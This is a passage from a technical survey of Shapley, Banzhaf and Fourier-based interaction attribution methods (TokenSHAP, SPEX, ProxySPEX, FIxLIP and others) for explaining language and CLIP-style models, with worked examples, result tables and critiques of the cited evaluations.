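One method replaces the on-off mask with a number for each token, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). Raising the number gradually reduces the model's attention to that token. Backpropagation, the method that computes slopes during training, then gives the slope of the output with respect to all these numbers at once. If the output were Owen's multilinear extension, these slopes would equal the leave-one-out scores, apart from the sign, because that function is a straight line in each variable. A network's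 output generally follows a curve as a token is gradually removed, so the slopes alone can give the wrong scores.

The correction requires the curvature along each dial. Let Hᵢⱼ be the rate at which the slope for token i changes as the dial for token j moves. Moving all the dials in a random direction g changes the slope for i by

Σ Hᵢⱼ · gⱼ, summed over all tokens j

Multiplying this by gᵢ and averaging over many random directions leaves only Hᵢᵢ, because the products gᵢgⱼ of different components average to zero. Each direction therefore provides information about every token. Higher-order corrections use complex random numbers in a similar way. The method also identifies the tokens whose errors are likely to be largest and masks them individually.

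If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, all the errors are at most a constant times ε with probability 0.99 after a number of calls of order

√(log(1/ε))/ε

Halving the error takes roughly twice as many calls, compared with four times as many for ordinary sampling. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to the same kind of call can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes slopes and higher derivatives, and the analyst needs access to the model's internals.

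Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with a question and 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. They scored that passage exactly and estimated the other 11 from eight random directions, repeating the experiment 128 times. The estimated terms shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those of a simpler method that does not use backpropagation. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that, with 12 passages, masking each one in turn may be faster. They have not yet measured the savings on a long prompt.

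## Single-token scores and interactions in language models, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Patel, Garnelo and colleagues used Shapley and Banzhaf values to choose which words to include in a text model's vocabulary. In *Game-theoretic Vocabulary Selection via the Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, the players are the words of the vocabulary, and v(S) is the model's performance when its vocabulary is limited to the words in S. The highest-scoring words form a smaller vocabulary, which saves memory. Because these scores measure a word's usefulness across a whole dataset, explaining a single answer requires a different game, in which the players are parts of a single prompt.

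### Players in a prompt

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) treats the tokens or longer substrings of a prompt as players. The model writes a new answer to each shortened prompt, and v(S) measures how similar the new answer's wording is to the original's. A token's score is the average similarity over the prompts that include it, minus the average over the prompts that leave it out. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call this a Shapley value, but when computed over all coalitions it is the Banzhaf value. In the three-word example, the score for "never" would be 1, whereas its Shapley value is 4/3.

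TokenSHAP always samples the n prompts that omit exactly one token, which pulls its scores toward leave-one-out scores. The published algorithm samples only those n prompts, presumably because of a misprint, so it would rank tokens exactly as leave-one-out scores do. To test the method, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones, compared with 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show almost no gap, so this is weak evidence for the method.

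*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) explains answers to questions about long documents. Its players are first whole passages, then the sentences of the important passages, and finally the words of the important sentences. The model again writes new answers. When a passage joins a coalition, the method counts only the answers that become more probable, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel. In the three-word example, this rule would give "fails" a score of 1.5, although its Banzhaf value is 0. The rule is not linear, so its scores are not semivalues.

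Enouen and colleagues drew coalitions with Shapley weights, with p = 0.5, and with p = 0.1, the last "to consider smaller sets of documents". Setting p = 0.1 makes sense when several passages contain the answer. If five do, each one matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in 6 percent of coalitions at p = 0.5 and 66 percent at p = 0.1.

Skipping the words of unimportant passages saved most of the computing time. The method also checks in a single step whether the model repeats an answer it has already given. Together, these cut the time for a word-level explanation of the model T5-XXL from 20.3 hours to as little as 1.1 hours.

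In *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the players are the tokens of a source text. To explain one token of an answer, the method finds the places in the source where the internal representation of the preceding text is most similar to that of the text before the answer token. Each place counts as a vote for the token that follows it. The value v(S) is 1 if the votes from S favor the answer token and 0 otherwise. An algorithm for nearest-neighbor classifiers then computes exact Shapley values, without running the language model on masked versions of the source.

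Xiao and colleagues report that their method traces answer tokens to their sources 11 to 23 percent more accurately than earlier methods on two benchmarks. The method is useful for checking a number or a name, but it only shows which parts of the source resemble the answer. It does not measure what would change if the model could not read those parts.

None of these scores can show that "never" and "fails" affect the output as a pair. The regressions described earlier can, but they need a term for every group, and a 1,000-word text has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find the important groups without listing every possible one.

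### The Fourier transform of a game

SPEX describes a game by its Fourier coefficients, one for each set T of tokens:

F(T) = 1/2ⁿ · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S), summed over all coalitions S

An output counts positively if the coalition keeps an even number of the tokens in T, and negatively if it keeps an odd number. The same signs turn the coefficients back into outputs:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T), summed over all sets T

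For a single token i, the sum adds every output without i and subtracts every output with i. Each group contains half of the 2ⁿ outputs, so F(i) is half of the average output without i minus half of the average output with i. The Banzhaf value is the difference between the same averages in the other order, which gives

Banzhaf value of i = −2 · F(i)

For a group S, the factor is (−2)^|S|, and the result is the Banzhaf interaction index.

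| Set | Fourier coefficient | Banzhaf score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – |
| never | −0.5 | 1 |
| fails | 0 | 0 |
| impress | −0.5 | 1 |
| never, fails | 1.5 | 6 |
| never, impress | 0 | 0 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | −0.5 | 4 |

Apart from their signs, these are the coefficients in the orthogonal basis for p = 1/2 from the section on approximation, so the squares of all but the empty set's coefficient add up to the variance of the output over random masks. If an approximation drops some coefficients, its mean squared error is the sum of the dropped coefficients' squares. A few large coefficients therefore approximate the output well whenever their squares make up most of this variance.

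In the example, the pair "never" and "fails" holds 75 percent of it. The pair's coefficient alone predicts 1.5 when both words are present or both are masked, and −1.5 when only one is present. For the full input, this prediction is only half the actual score of 3. The three small coefficients hardly matter on average, but for the full input they all raise the prediction.

Möbius coefficients would be easier to interpret than Fourier coefficients, but Kang and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm based on them failed in practice because it amplified noise. If every output has an independent error with variance 1, the Möbius coefficient of five tokens has variance 32, while every Fourier coefficient has variance 1/2ⁿ. The Fourier transform, however, spreads out joint effects. An effect that needs k tokens is one Möbius coefficient but 2ᵏ Fourier coefficients, each 1/2ᵏ of its size. SPEX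 therefore works best when the important groups are few and small.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX gives each token a random string of eight bits. It then makes one mask for each of the 256 possible strings, keeping a token if its string and the mask's string both have a one in an odd number of positions. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs produces 256 sums, and each coefficient of the game is part of exactly one sum. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.

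To identify which set a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 masks but reverses certain tokens, masking them where it had kept them and keeping them where it had masked them. The sign of F(T) changes if SPEX reverses an odd number of the tokens in T. In the example, reversing either "never" or "fails" alone changes the sign for the pair "never" and "fails", but reversing "impress" does not. No other set has this pattern.

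SPEX reverses groups of tokens chosen according to a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code from digital communications. For 1,000 tokens this takes 55 rounds, compared with 1,000 rounds if tokens were reversed one at a time. The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which arise when smaller coefficients are part of the same sum. Decoding works if the number of wrong signs plus the number of tokens in the set is at most five.

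SPEX uses three independent assignments of strings. When it identifies a coefficient in one, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching sums in all three. This can leave another coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX keeps searching until it finds no new coefficients. For 1,000 words, this takes 3 · 256 · 56 = 43,008 model runs. The method depends on p = 1/2, because the basis functions for other values of p don't simply change sign when a token is reversed.

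### Results on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP with Llama-3.2-3B. The players are sentences in HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several articles, and words in DROP, where questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. They measured faithfulness as R², the share of the output's variance that an explanation predicts, on 10,000 new random masks per input.

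| Input | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | Banzhaf | LIME | Faith-Shap, pairs | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.82 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | – | 0.59 | 0.59 | – | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | – | 0.48 | 0.46 | – | −0.23 |
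| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | 0.53 | 0.53 | – | −0.31 |

SPEX's gain of about 20 percent over single-token methods is relative. On the longest reviews, for example, R² rises from 0.59 to 0.71. SPEX performs about as well as Faith-Banzhaf on texts short enough for the pairwise methods to run, so its main advantage is that it still works on longer ones.

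For the longest reviews, SPEX found 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words, and still predicted better than a formula with a score for every word. The model's behavior may be more complex than this suggests, because SPEX reports only the coefficients it can decode and leaves 29 percent of the variance unexplained. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) gives separate evidence that interactions in language models are sparse.

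In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identifies "never" and "fails" as an interacting pair. Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 percent of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between those occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the problem.

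Llama-3.2-3B also failed. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the closing sentence, a remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 percent. The deletion is a useful check because the remark is, if anything, a reason not to pull the lever.

### ProxySPEX: trees in place of codes

Tens of thousands of runs are expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reached the same faithfulness as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Their method has three main steps:

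1. Run the model on random masks that keep each token with probability 1/2.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. These are small decision trees that the program adds one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.
3. Convert the trees to Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough for the reviews and image captions they tested.

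The conversion works upward from the leaves. Suppose a tree first tests whether token i is present. Let L(S) be the coefficient for the set S in the branch where i is masked, and R(S) the coefficient for S in the branch where i is present. The whole tree then has the coefficient (L(S) + R(S))/2 for S and (L(S) − R(S))/2 for S with i added.

Trees suit the task because when a group of tokens has a large coefficient, its subgroups usually do too, a pattern Butler and colleagues call hierarchy. A tree chooses one token at a time, so it is likely to find a pair only if one member is already useful alone. For each of the largest coefficients, Butler and colleagues measured what share of the subsets with one token fewer were also among the largest. The share averaged above 80 percent on 20 samples from the reviews and captions.

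This evidence is limited because the measurements come from SPEX approximations with an R² above 0.9, so they describe inputs that SPEX approximates well. Part of the pattern also follows from the transform itself, since an effect that needs three tokens produces equally large coefficients for every subset of the three. Trees did worse on artificial games built from random five-token sets whose subsets did not have large coefficients.

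On the three text datasets and the image captions, ProxySPEX was 15 to 25 percent more faithful on average than LASSO, an additive regression that sets weak scores to zero. Its total computing time was about a third of that of SPEX on the reviews and a fifth on the captions. (The main text gives 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question datasets, while the appendix gives a 3-billion-parameter one.)

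Both papers convert Fourier coefficients into the familiar scores. The last two columns apply the formulas to the three-word example.

| Score | Formula | never | never, fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | (−2)^\|S\| · F(S) | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley | (−2)^\|S\| · Σ F(R)/(\|R\|−\|S\|+1), over sets R that contain S and have \|R\|−\|S\| even | 4/3 | 6 |
| Faith-Banzhaf up to size k | (−2)^\|S\| · Σ F(R), over sets R that contain S and have at most k tokens | −2 (k = 2) | 6 (k = 2) |
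| Möbius | (−2)^\|S\| · Σ F(R), over all sets R that contain S | −1 | 4 |

Butler and colleagues print −2 · F(S) for the Banzhaf interaction of every group S, which is correct only for single tokens. For the pair "never" and "fails", this formula would give −3, which has the wrong sign. Kang and colleagues derive the factor (−2)^|S| instead of −2.

Weighted Banzhaf values follow in the same way. If a token stays with probability p, its sign averages 1 − 2p, so

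weighted Banzhaf value of i = −2 · Σ (1−2p)^(|R|−1) · F(R), summed over all sets R that contain i

For "never" at p = 0.7, this is −2 · (−0.5 − 0.4·1.5 − 0.16·0.5) = 2.36, as before. Odd powers of 1 − 2p average zero over p from 0 to 1, so a Shapley value uses only sets of odd size. An analyst can therefore compute scores for any p from a finished SPEX explanation without running the model again, but the scores may be inaccurate because the explanation comes from half-masked inputs.

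*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* introduces ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX. ProxySPEX has to discard many Fourier coefficients because their number can grow exponentially with the depth of a tree. ProxySHAP calculates interactions directly from the leaves, in time proportional to the size of the trees. It can also correct for the trees' errors, as Witter and colleagues do for single tokens. This correction helps most with fewer than about 30 players and can make the scores of larger groups worse. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX on tests covering 54 datasets, but the language tests had at most 25 players because they needed exact values for comparison.

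### Why random masks favor Banzhaf scores

The faithfulness test keeps each token with probability 1/2. Hammer and Holzman proved in 1992 that the additive formula with Banzhaf values as slopes has the highest possible R² on such masks. Faith-Banzhaf likewise has the highest R² among formulas that also include terms for pairs of tokens. Shapley scores can therefore match but not exceed the Banzhaf R² on this test, however accurately an analyst estimates them.

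In the three-word example, the Banzhaf fit has an R² of 0.17. An additive formula with the exact Shapley values has an R² of −0.61, which is worse than predicting the average output for every mask. Most of the difference comes from the formula's constant rather than its word scores. The Shapley formula has to match the outputs for the empty and the full input, so its average prediction is 1.5, while the average output is 0. With a freely chosen constant, the same Shapley values would reach 0.14. When masks are drawn at p = 0.9, the original Shapley formula does better, with an R² of 0.24 compared with −0.21 for the Banzhaf fit.

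The same effect could explain much of the −17.31 for SHAP on long reviews. Suppose 1,500 words contribute equally to an output. The outputs for random half-masked versions then have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percent of the total change from the empty to the full text. If the Shapley formula is off by a constant 5.5 percent of that change, its R² is about −17. Sampling error probably contributes too. Kang and colleagues say that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict outputs for masked texts.

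The comparison of SPEX with LIME and Banzhaf scores is fairer, because Banzhaf scores are fitted to exactly these masks and LIME gives nearly the same results as Banzhaf. SPEX's advantage over them is good evidence that interactions matter on half-masked text. But 95 percent of random masks for a 1,000-word review keep between 469 and 531 words, so a high R² is weak evidence that a method is accurate on the full review or with three words missing.

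### Removal tests and labeled sentences

Removal tests use inputs closer to the original. The analyst uses each method to predict which r tokens would change the output most if removed together, then masks those tokens and measures the actual change. For 32 to 63 players, SPEX did better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA and about as well as the pairwise methods on reviews. On longer texts, it did better than all single-token methods. Butler and colleagues ran tests with smaller budgets, in which SPEX did worse than LASSO except on reviews. In the same tests, removing the tokens selected with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those selected with LASSO.

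These results are more convincing evidence about the actual text than R² is, because a formula fitted to half-masked inputs has no built-in advantage here. However, neither paper tests leave-one-out scores, an obvious competitor because they identify the best token by definition when r = 1.

ProxySPEX also passed a removal test that involved pruning Llama-3.1-8B. The players were 96 attention heads, the parts of the model that pass information between tokens, and v(S) was the accuracy on 120 history questions with only the heads in S left on in the chosen layers. Models pruned using ProxySPEX correctly answered more of the remaining 111 questions, which were not used in the fit, than models pruned using LASSO.

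HotpotQA allows another check because people have marked the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions for each question and measured the share of sentences in them that people had marked. SPEX had a higher share than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap with triples at every number of runs. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest triple SPEX found was exactly the three marked sentences.

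However, the measure does not test whether SPEX found the right combinations, because a single marked sentence counts as much as a correct group of three. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026), the second of whom co-authored SPEX, raise the related objection that the labels form a flat list, while SPEX returns groups. They add that researchers find complex interactions hard to interpret, and that no one has yet shown that SPEX's findings can improve a model.

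A model may also answer from memory, in which case low scores for the marked sentences would be correct. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends TokenShapley to this case. It adds up the positive token scores in each of k text segments and treats a segment as a source of the answer only if it has at least 1/k of the total. If any score is positive, at least one segment meets this threshold, so the rule alone cannot show that an answer came entirely from memory.

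### Larger models and other values of p

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, using five components of an agent's instructions as players. Five players form only 32 coalitions, so the Shapley values and interactions need no sampling. The interference between components reversed between the two models, so an explanation of a small model may not carry over to a large one. In 183 cases, a component added more to a larger set of components than to a smaller one. Choosing components one at a time is therefore unreliable, because a component that looks useless at first may become valuable after others are added. The study does not show whether the same is true when the players are hundreds of words.

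No 2026 study appears to compare several values of p on the same text. Liaw and colleagues cover p = 1, and ProxySHAP covers Shapley and Banzhaf interactions. Enouen and colleagues used p = 10 percent in 2024, which remains an exception. Tests of faithfulness at other values of p used models that match images with captions.

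## Weighted Banzhaf scores in image-text models, 2025

CLIP and its successors SigLIP and SigLIP-2 rate how well a caption fits an image, and they serve as the visual part of larger models that answer questions about images. Their ratings can be badly wrong. CLIP, for example, sometimes treats clearly different images as similar and has trouble with directions and counting. To explain individual ratings, Baniecki and colleagues developed FIxLIP, short for "faithful interaction explanations" of models that learn from language and images together. They tested weighted Banzhaf interactions at p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 against Shapley interactions and against methods based on gradients or attention.

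### Patches and words in one game

The players are all the image patches and caption tokens. A coalition's value is the cosine from the first section, which compares the vectors that CLIP's two separate networks produce from the masked image and the masked caption.

The program multiplies this cosine by a constant that the model learned in training, about 100 for CLIP and 112 for SigLIP-2. This changes the size of all scores but not their order.

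To mask a patch, FIxLIP sets its pixels to zero after the usual color normalization, which leaves a patch of uniform color. To mask a word, it switches off the model's attention to that word. The markers for the beginning and end of the caption are never masked and receive no score. Baniecki and colleagues also checked that a fully masked input has about the same value for captions of different lengths, so caption length barely affects the zero point of the scores.

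FIxLIP then computes the weighted Banzhaf fit described in the section on approximation. The fit has a constant e₀, a score eᵢ for each token and a score eᵢⱼ for each pair of tokens, which can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word. It minimizes the squared error over all coalitions, with each coalition weighted by its probability at the chosen p. Baniecki and colleagues call this weighted error p-faithfulness, although a lower value means a more faithful explanation.

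A simplified version of CLIP shows why pairs of a patch and a word matter so much. Suppose each patch i adds a vector uᵢ to an image vector that starts at u₀, and each word j adds a vector wⱼ to a text vector that starts at w₀. Leaving out the division by the vectors' lengths, the similarity is the product of the two sums:

(u₀ + Σ uᵢ) · (w₀ + Σ wⱼ) = u₀·w₀ + Σ uᵢ·w₀ + Σ u₀·wⱼ + Σ uᵢ·wⱼ

The last term contains one effect for every pair of a patch and a word. A pairwise formula is exact for this model, whereas a single score for a patch combines its effects with all the words. For example, a patch that shows a cat might have a positive effect with the word "cat" and a negative one with "tractor", and the two could cancel. In the real model, both networks mix information between tokens, and the cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors. These steps create further effects, including interactions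 between two words or two patches.

An analyst can still make an ordinary heat map by adding p times a token's pair scores to the token's own score, as described in the section on approximation.

### The case for a higher p

Baniecki and colleagues give two reasons for using weighted Banzhaf interactions instead of Shapley interactions. One is that the analyst can set p above 1/2 to avoid many of the masked inputs that hardly resemble an image or a caption. The table shows how much raising p changes the inputs for a caption of ten words and an image of 49 patches.

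| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of patches kept | 14.7 | 24.5 | 34.3 |
| Chance that at most three words remain | 65% | 17% | 1% |

A higher p makes the inputs more natural, but at p = 0.7 the model still receives an image with about 30% of its patches blanked out. No one has measured how many patches can be blanked out before CLIP no longer processes the input like an ordinary image.

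In the appendix's only indirect test, Baniecki and colleagues fitted explanations at one value of p and used them to rank inputs masked at another. Explanations fitted at p = 0.7 did much better on masks drawn at p = 0.3 than explanations fitted at p = 0.3 did on masks drawn at p = 0.7. The researchers regard this as further support for a high p.

The mathematics does not guarantee this result. In the three-word example, each of the two pairwise fits has a mean squared error of 0.81 on the other's masks. Because the outputs vary more at p = 0.7, the fit from p = 0.3 explains 80 percent of the variance there, while the fit from p = 0.7 explains only 58 percent at p = 0.3. The advantage of p = 0.7 therefore reflects how CLIP responds to masking and could be different for another model.

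### Scoring every image against every caption

The other reason for using weighted Banzhaf interactions is speed. With a fixed p, the analyst masks every token independently, so the image masks and caption masks can be drawn separately. CLIP also processes the image and caption separately, so FIxLIP can compute vectors for 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, then compare every image with every caption. This gives a million values of the game from 1,000 runs of each network, and the cosines take almost no time to calculate.

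FIxLIP draws more masks for whichever input has more tokens. The ratio of masked images to masked captions is the square of the ratio of patches to words. With 49 patches and ten words, pairing about 7,100 masked images with 300 masked captions gives 2.1 million values.

Baniecki and colleagues write that it is unknown whether Shapley weights can also be split into independent weights for images and captions. For the usual regression weights, a small case shows that they cannot. Take two patches and two words. A coalition of one or three tokens then has weight 1/4, and a coalition of two tokens has weight 1/8. If the weights were products of an image part and a caption part, the following two products would have to be equal, because both contain the same four parts:

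- (one patch, no word) times (two patches, one word) = 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16
- (one patch, one word) times (two patches, no word) = 1/8 · 1/8 = 1/64

A fast method for Shapley interactions may still be possible. Shapley weights are a mixture of weights with different values of p, and for each p the image and the caption are independent. An analyst could therefore draw a separate grid of images and captions for each of several values of p, although Baniecki and colleagues do not test this.

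### How much a million values are worth

The values in such a grid are not independent of each other. If one masked image happens to be unusual, it affects all 1,000 comparisons that use it. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the grid still gives an unbiased estimate of an explanation's error, and they bound its variance. Let V be the variance of the squared error on a single random input. With m_I masked images and m_T masked captions,

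V/(m_I · m_T) ≤ variance of the estimate ≤ V · (m_I + m_T)/(m_I · m_T)

The lower bound is the variance that m_I · m_T independent inputs would give. For 1,000 images and 1,000 captions, the bounds imply that the million values are equivalent to between 500 and a million independent ones.

Their proof also contains an exact formula, which becomes easier to interpret when V is split into three parts. Let A be the part that comes from the choice of image mask alone, B the part from the choice of caption mask alone, and C the part that depends on the combination. Then

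variance of the estimate = A/m_I + B/m_T + C/(m_I · m_T)

With 1,000 images and 1,000 captions, the grid's variance is never more than V/1,000, the variance from pairing each image with just one caption. The grid helps most when the error depends on which image goes with which caption. If some masked images are hard to predict whatever the caption, adding captions does not help, and the analyst needs more images.

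The theorem covers the estimated error of a given explanation, while the evidence on errors in the individual scores is experimental. On SigLIP-2, the grid reduced the time spent running the model by a factor of more than 20, but the whole calculation became only about five times faster because drawing the masks and solving the regression also take time. FIxLIP is still slow compared with gradient methods, which take about one second per input.

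The number of pairs is a separate problem. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP therefore first calculates single-token scores, keeps the 72 tokens with the largest absolute scores, and fits only the 2,556 pairs among them. Alternatively, it fits only the 5,880 pairs that combine a patch with a caption token.

The filter can discard the tokens for which pair scores are most useful. In the three-word example at p = 0.5, "fails" has a single score of 0 and would be discarded first, although its interaction with "never" is the largest effect in the game. Keeping all pairs of a patch and a word avoids this problem but leaves out pairs of words, such as "never" and "fails".

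### Inserting and deleting tokens

To compare FIxLIP with other methods, Baniecki and colleagues extended a common test to explanations that score pairs of tokens. For every number of tokens k, they use the explanation to choose the k tokens that should give the highest similarity and the k that should give the lowest, then run the model on both selections. The score, called AID, is the area between the two curves of similarity against k. A random explanation scores 0 on average.

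Single-token scores select the top k and bottom k tokens, so each selection contains the previous one as k grows, which need not happen with pair scores. In the three-word example, the pairwise fit at p = 0.7 correctly selects "impress" as the best single word and "never fails" as the best two. It also selects the worst words at each size, so its total difference is (2 + 2) + (1 + 2) = 7, the highest possible. The weighted Banzhaf values at the same p rank "never" first and "impress" last, for a total of (−1 − 2) + (1 + 2) = 0, which is no better than chance.

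For CLIP, the test used 1,000 images with captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FIxLIP did better than three existing methods:

- GAME, which uses the model's attention to score single tokens
- Grad-ECLIP, which uses gradients to measure how much each patch and word influences the two vectors
- exCLIP, which uses gradients to score pairs of a patch and a word (an earlier version of the FIxLIP paper calls it XCLIP)

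Unlike the gradient methods, FIxLIP also found tokens whose removal raises the similarity. In a photograph of a man and a child in a restaurant, it hid the smiling faces but left "man", "child" and "smiling" in the caption, and the similarity fell below that of a fully masked input. A method with single-token scores left the word "restaurant" in place, which kept the similarity near that of the fully masked input.

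As expected, explanations with p = 0.7 were more accurate when less than half of the input was missing, and explanations with p = 0.3 were more accurate when more was missing. A high p is therefore better for finding a few tokens that the model cannot do without, and a low p is better for finding a few tokens that are enough by themselves.

The comparison favors FIxLIP because it fits its scores to masked inputs and the test measures predictions on masked inputs, whereas the gradient methods never use any. exCLIP also gives no scores to single tokens or to pairs within the image or within the caption, and Baniecki and colleagues suspect that this is why it ranks selections poorly. The 1,000 inputs were those to which the model gave the highest similarity, so the results provide little evidence about captions that fit badly, where an explanation might be most useful. With 196 patches instead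 of 49, FIxLIP still did best but became less accurate. exCLIP was left out of that comparison because it ran out of memory on captions longer than 24 tokens.

In another test, Baniecki and colleagues drew 1,000 random masks per input and measured how well each explanation predicted the ranking of the resulting similarity scores. GAME, Grad-ECLIP and exCLIP reached rank correlations of only about 0.5. Among the weighted Banzhaf explanations, those fitted at p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 each did best on masks drawn at the same p. This confirms that the fitting works, but it doesn't show which p is best, because each explanation minimizes the error on masks drawn at its own p. Shapley interactions did well on average across the three values of p but were not the best at any of them.

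### The pointing game

The pointing game checks whether an explanation connects words with the right parts of an image. Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one image, for example of a cat, a goldfish, a plane and a pizza. The caption names one to four of the objects. They used ten combinations with 50 images each, giving 500 inputs for each caption length.

A pair score counts as correct if it is positive and joins a word to its own photograph, or if it is negative and joins a word to one of the other photographs. The result is

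score = (sum of the sizes of all correct pair scores) / (sum of the sizes of all pair scores between words and patches)

| Method | 49 patches, one object | 49 patches, four objects | 196 patches, one object | 196 patches, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
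| exCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Single-token methods do badly with four objects because the test's design prevents them from scoring well. Baniecki and colleagues set these methods' pair scores to zero. Taken literally, this would make the result zero divided by zero, so the published numbers probably come from using the same map of patch scores for every word. If such a map has no negative scores, each patch is right for at most one of the words, and the result cannot exceed 1/2 with two objects, 1/3 with three and 1/4 with four. Grad-ECLIP's results for CLIP with 49 patches are close to these limits, at 0.45, 0.33 and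 0.28. Baniecki and colleagues call the test a sanity check. It shows that one heat map cannot explain several words at once, but not that Grad-ECLIP's heat maps are wrong.

The one-object column is a fairer comparison because a single map could score up to 1 there. For CLIP with 49 patches, the best pair scores still do better, reaching 0.83 compared with 0.70 for the best single-token scores.

Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the expected result of a random explanation, but this is correct only if all the random scores are positive. If half of them are negative, three quarters of the negative ones link a word to the wrong photograph and count as correct. The expected result is then ½ · ¼ + ½ · ¾ = 0.5. Results of about 0.8 for pair scores are clearly better than 0.5, but the margin is smaller than a comparison with 0.25 suggests.

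### Shapley or Banzhaf?

Neither Shapley nor weighted Banzhaf scores are clearly better in the pointing game. For CLIP with 49 patches and four objects, Shapley is slightly ahead, at 0.37 against 0.35 for single tokens and 0.86 against 0.85 for pairs. For CLIP with 196 patches, weighted Banzhaf with p = 0.5 does best for pairs, at 0.81 against 0.79 for Shapley. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviation between inputs, which is about 0.05.

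The best p also varies with the number of patches. With 49 patches, the four-object results rise with p, from 0.81 to 0.85. With 196 patches, p = 0.7 does worse than p = 0.5 and hardly better than p = 0.3. If the argument from unrecognizable inputs holds, p = 0.7 should have an advantage in both cases.

Weighted Banzhaf interactions also had a larger budget than Shapley interactions, up to 2²¹ values of the game (about 2.1 million) compared with 2¹⁷ (about 131,000). Baniecki and colleagues chose these budgets to make the running times about equal. This is the right comparison for an analyst who has to wait for the result, but it does not show which weights are better in principle. Shapley interactions might gain a little with equal budgets. The gain would probably be small for CLIP with 49 patches, because a formula for 49 patches and four words has only 1,432 coefficients, and even the smaller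 budget provides more than 90 values for each.

exCLIP has the highest four-object scores for both versions of CLIP, although it was poor at ranking selections of tokens. The pointing game counts only pairs of a patch and a word, which are the only effects that exCLIP measures. A later comparison by Baniecki and colleagues in 2026 also put exCLIP ahead of FIxLIP on four objects, by 0.86 to 0.79 for CLIP with 196 patches. For the question of which part of the image a word refers to, exCLIP is therefore a good choice. For predicting what happens when part of the input is missing, FIxLIP is better.

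Moeller et al. (2025), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, developed exCLIP and used it to study what CLIP has learned. They found that CLIP matches parts of a caption to regions of an image and also accounts for mismatches. How well it does this varies greatly between kinds of objects and changes on images unlike those in the training data. Some of the differences between methods in the pointing game may therefore depend on which ten objects Baniecki and colleagues chose.

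In the pointing game, SigLIP-2 scored higher than CLIP at both patch sizes. With the larger patches and four objects, it scored 0.89 to CLIP's 0.85. Part of this difference may come from the layout. The CLIP image is seven patches wide, so patches in the middle overlap two photographs, whereas the SigLIP-2 image is eight patches wide and divides evenly. With the smaller patches, both images are 14 patches wide, and SigLIP-2 still scored higher, at 0.87 to 0.82.

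### "Doll" and "dollar"

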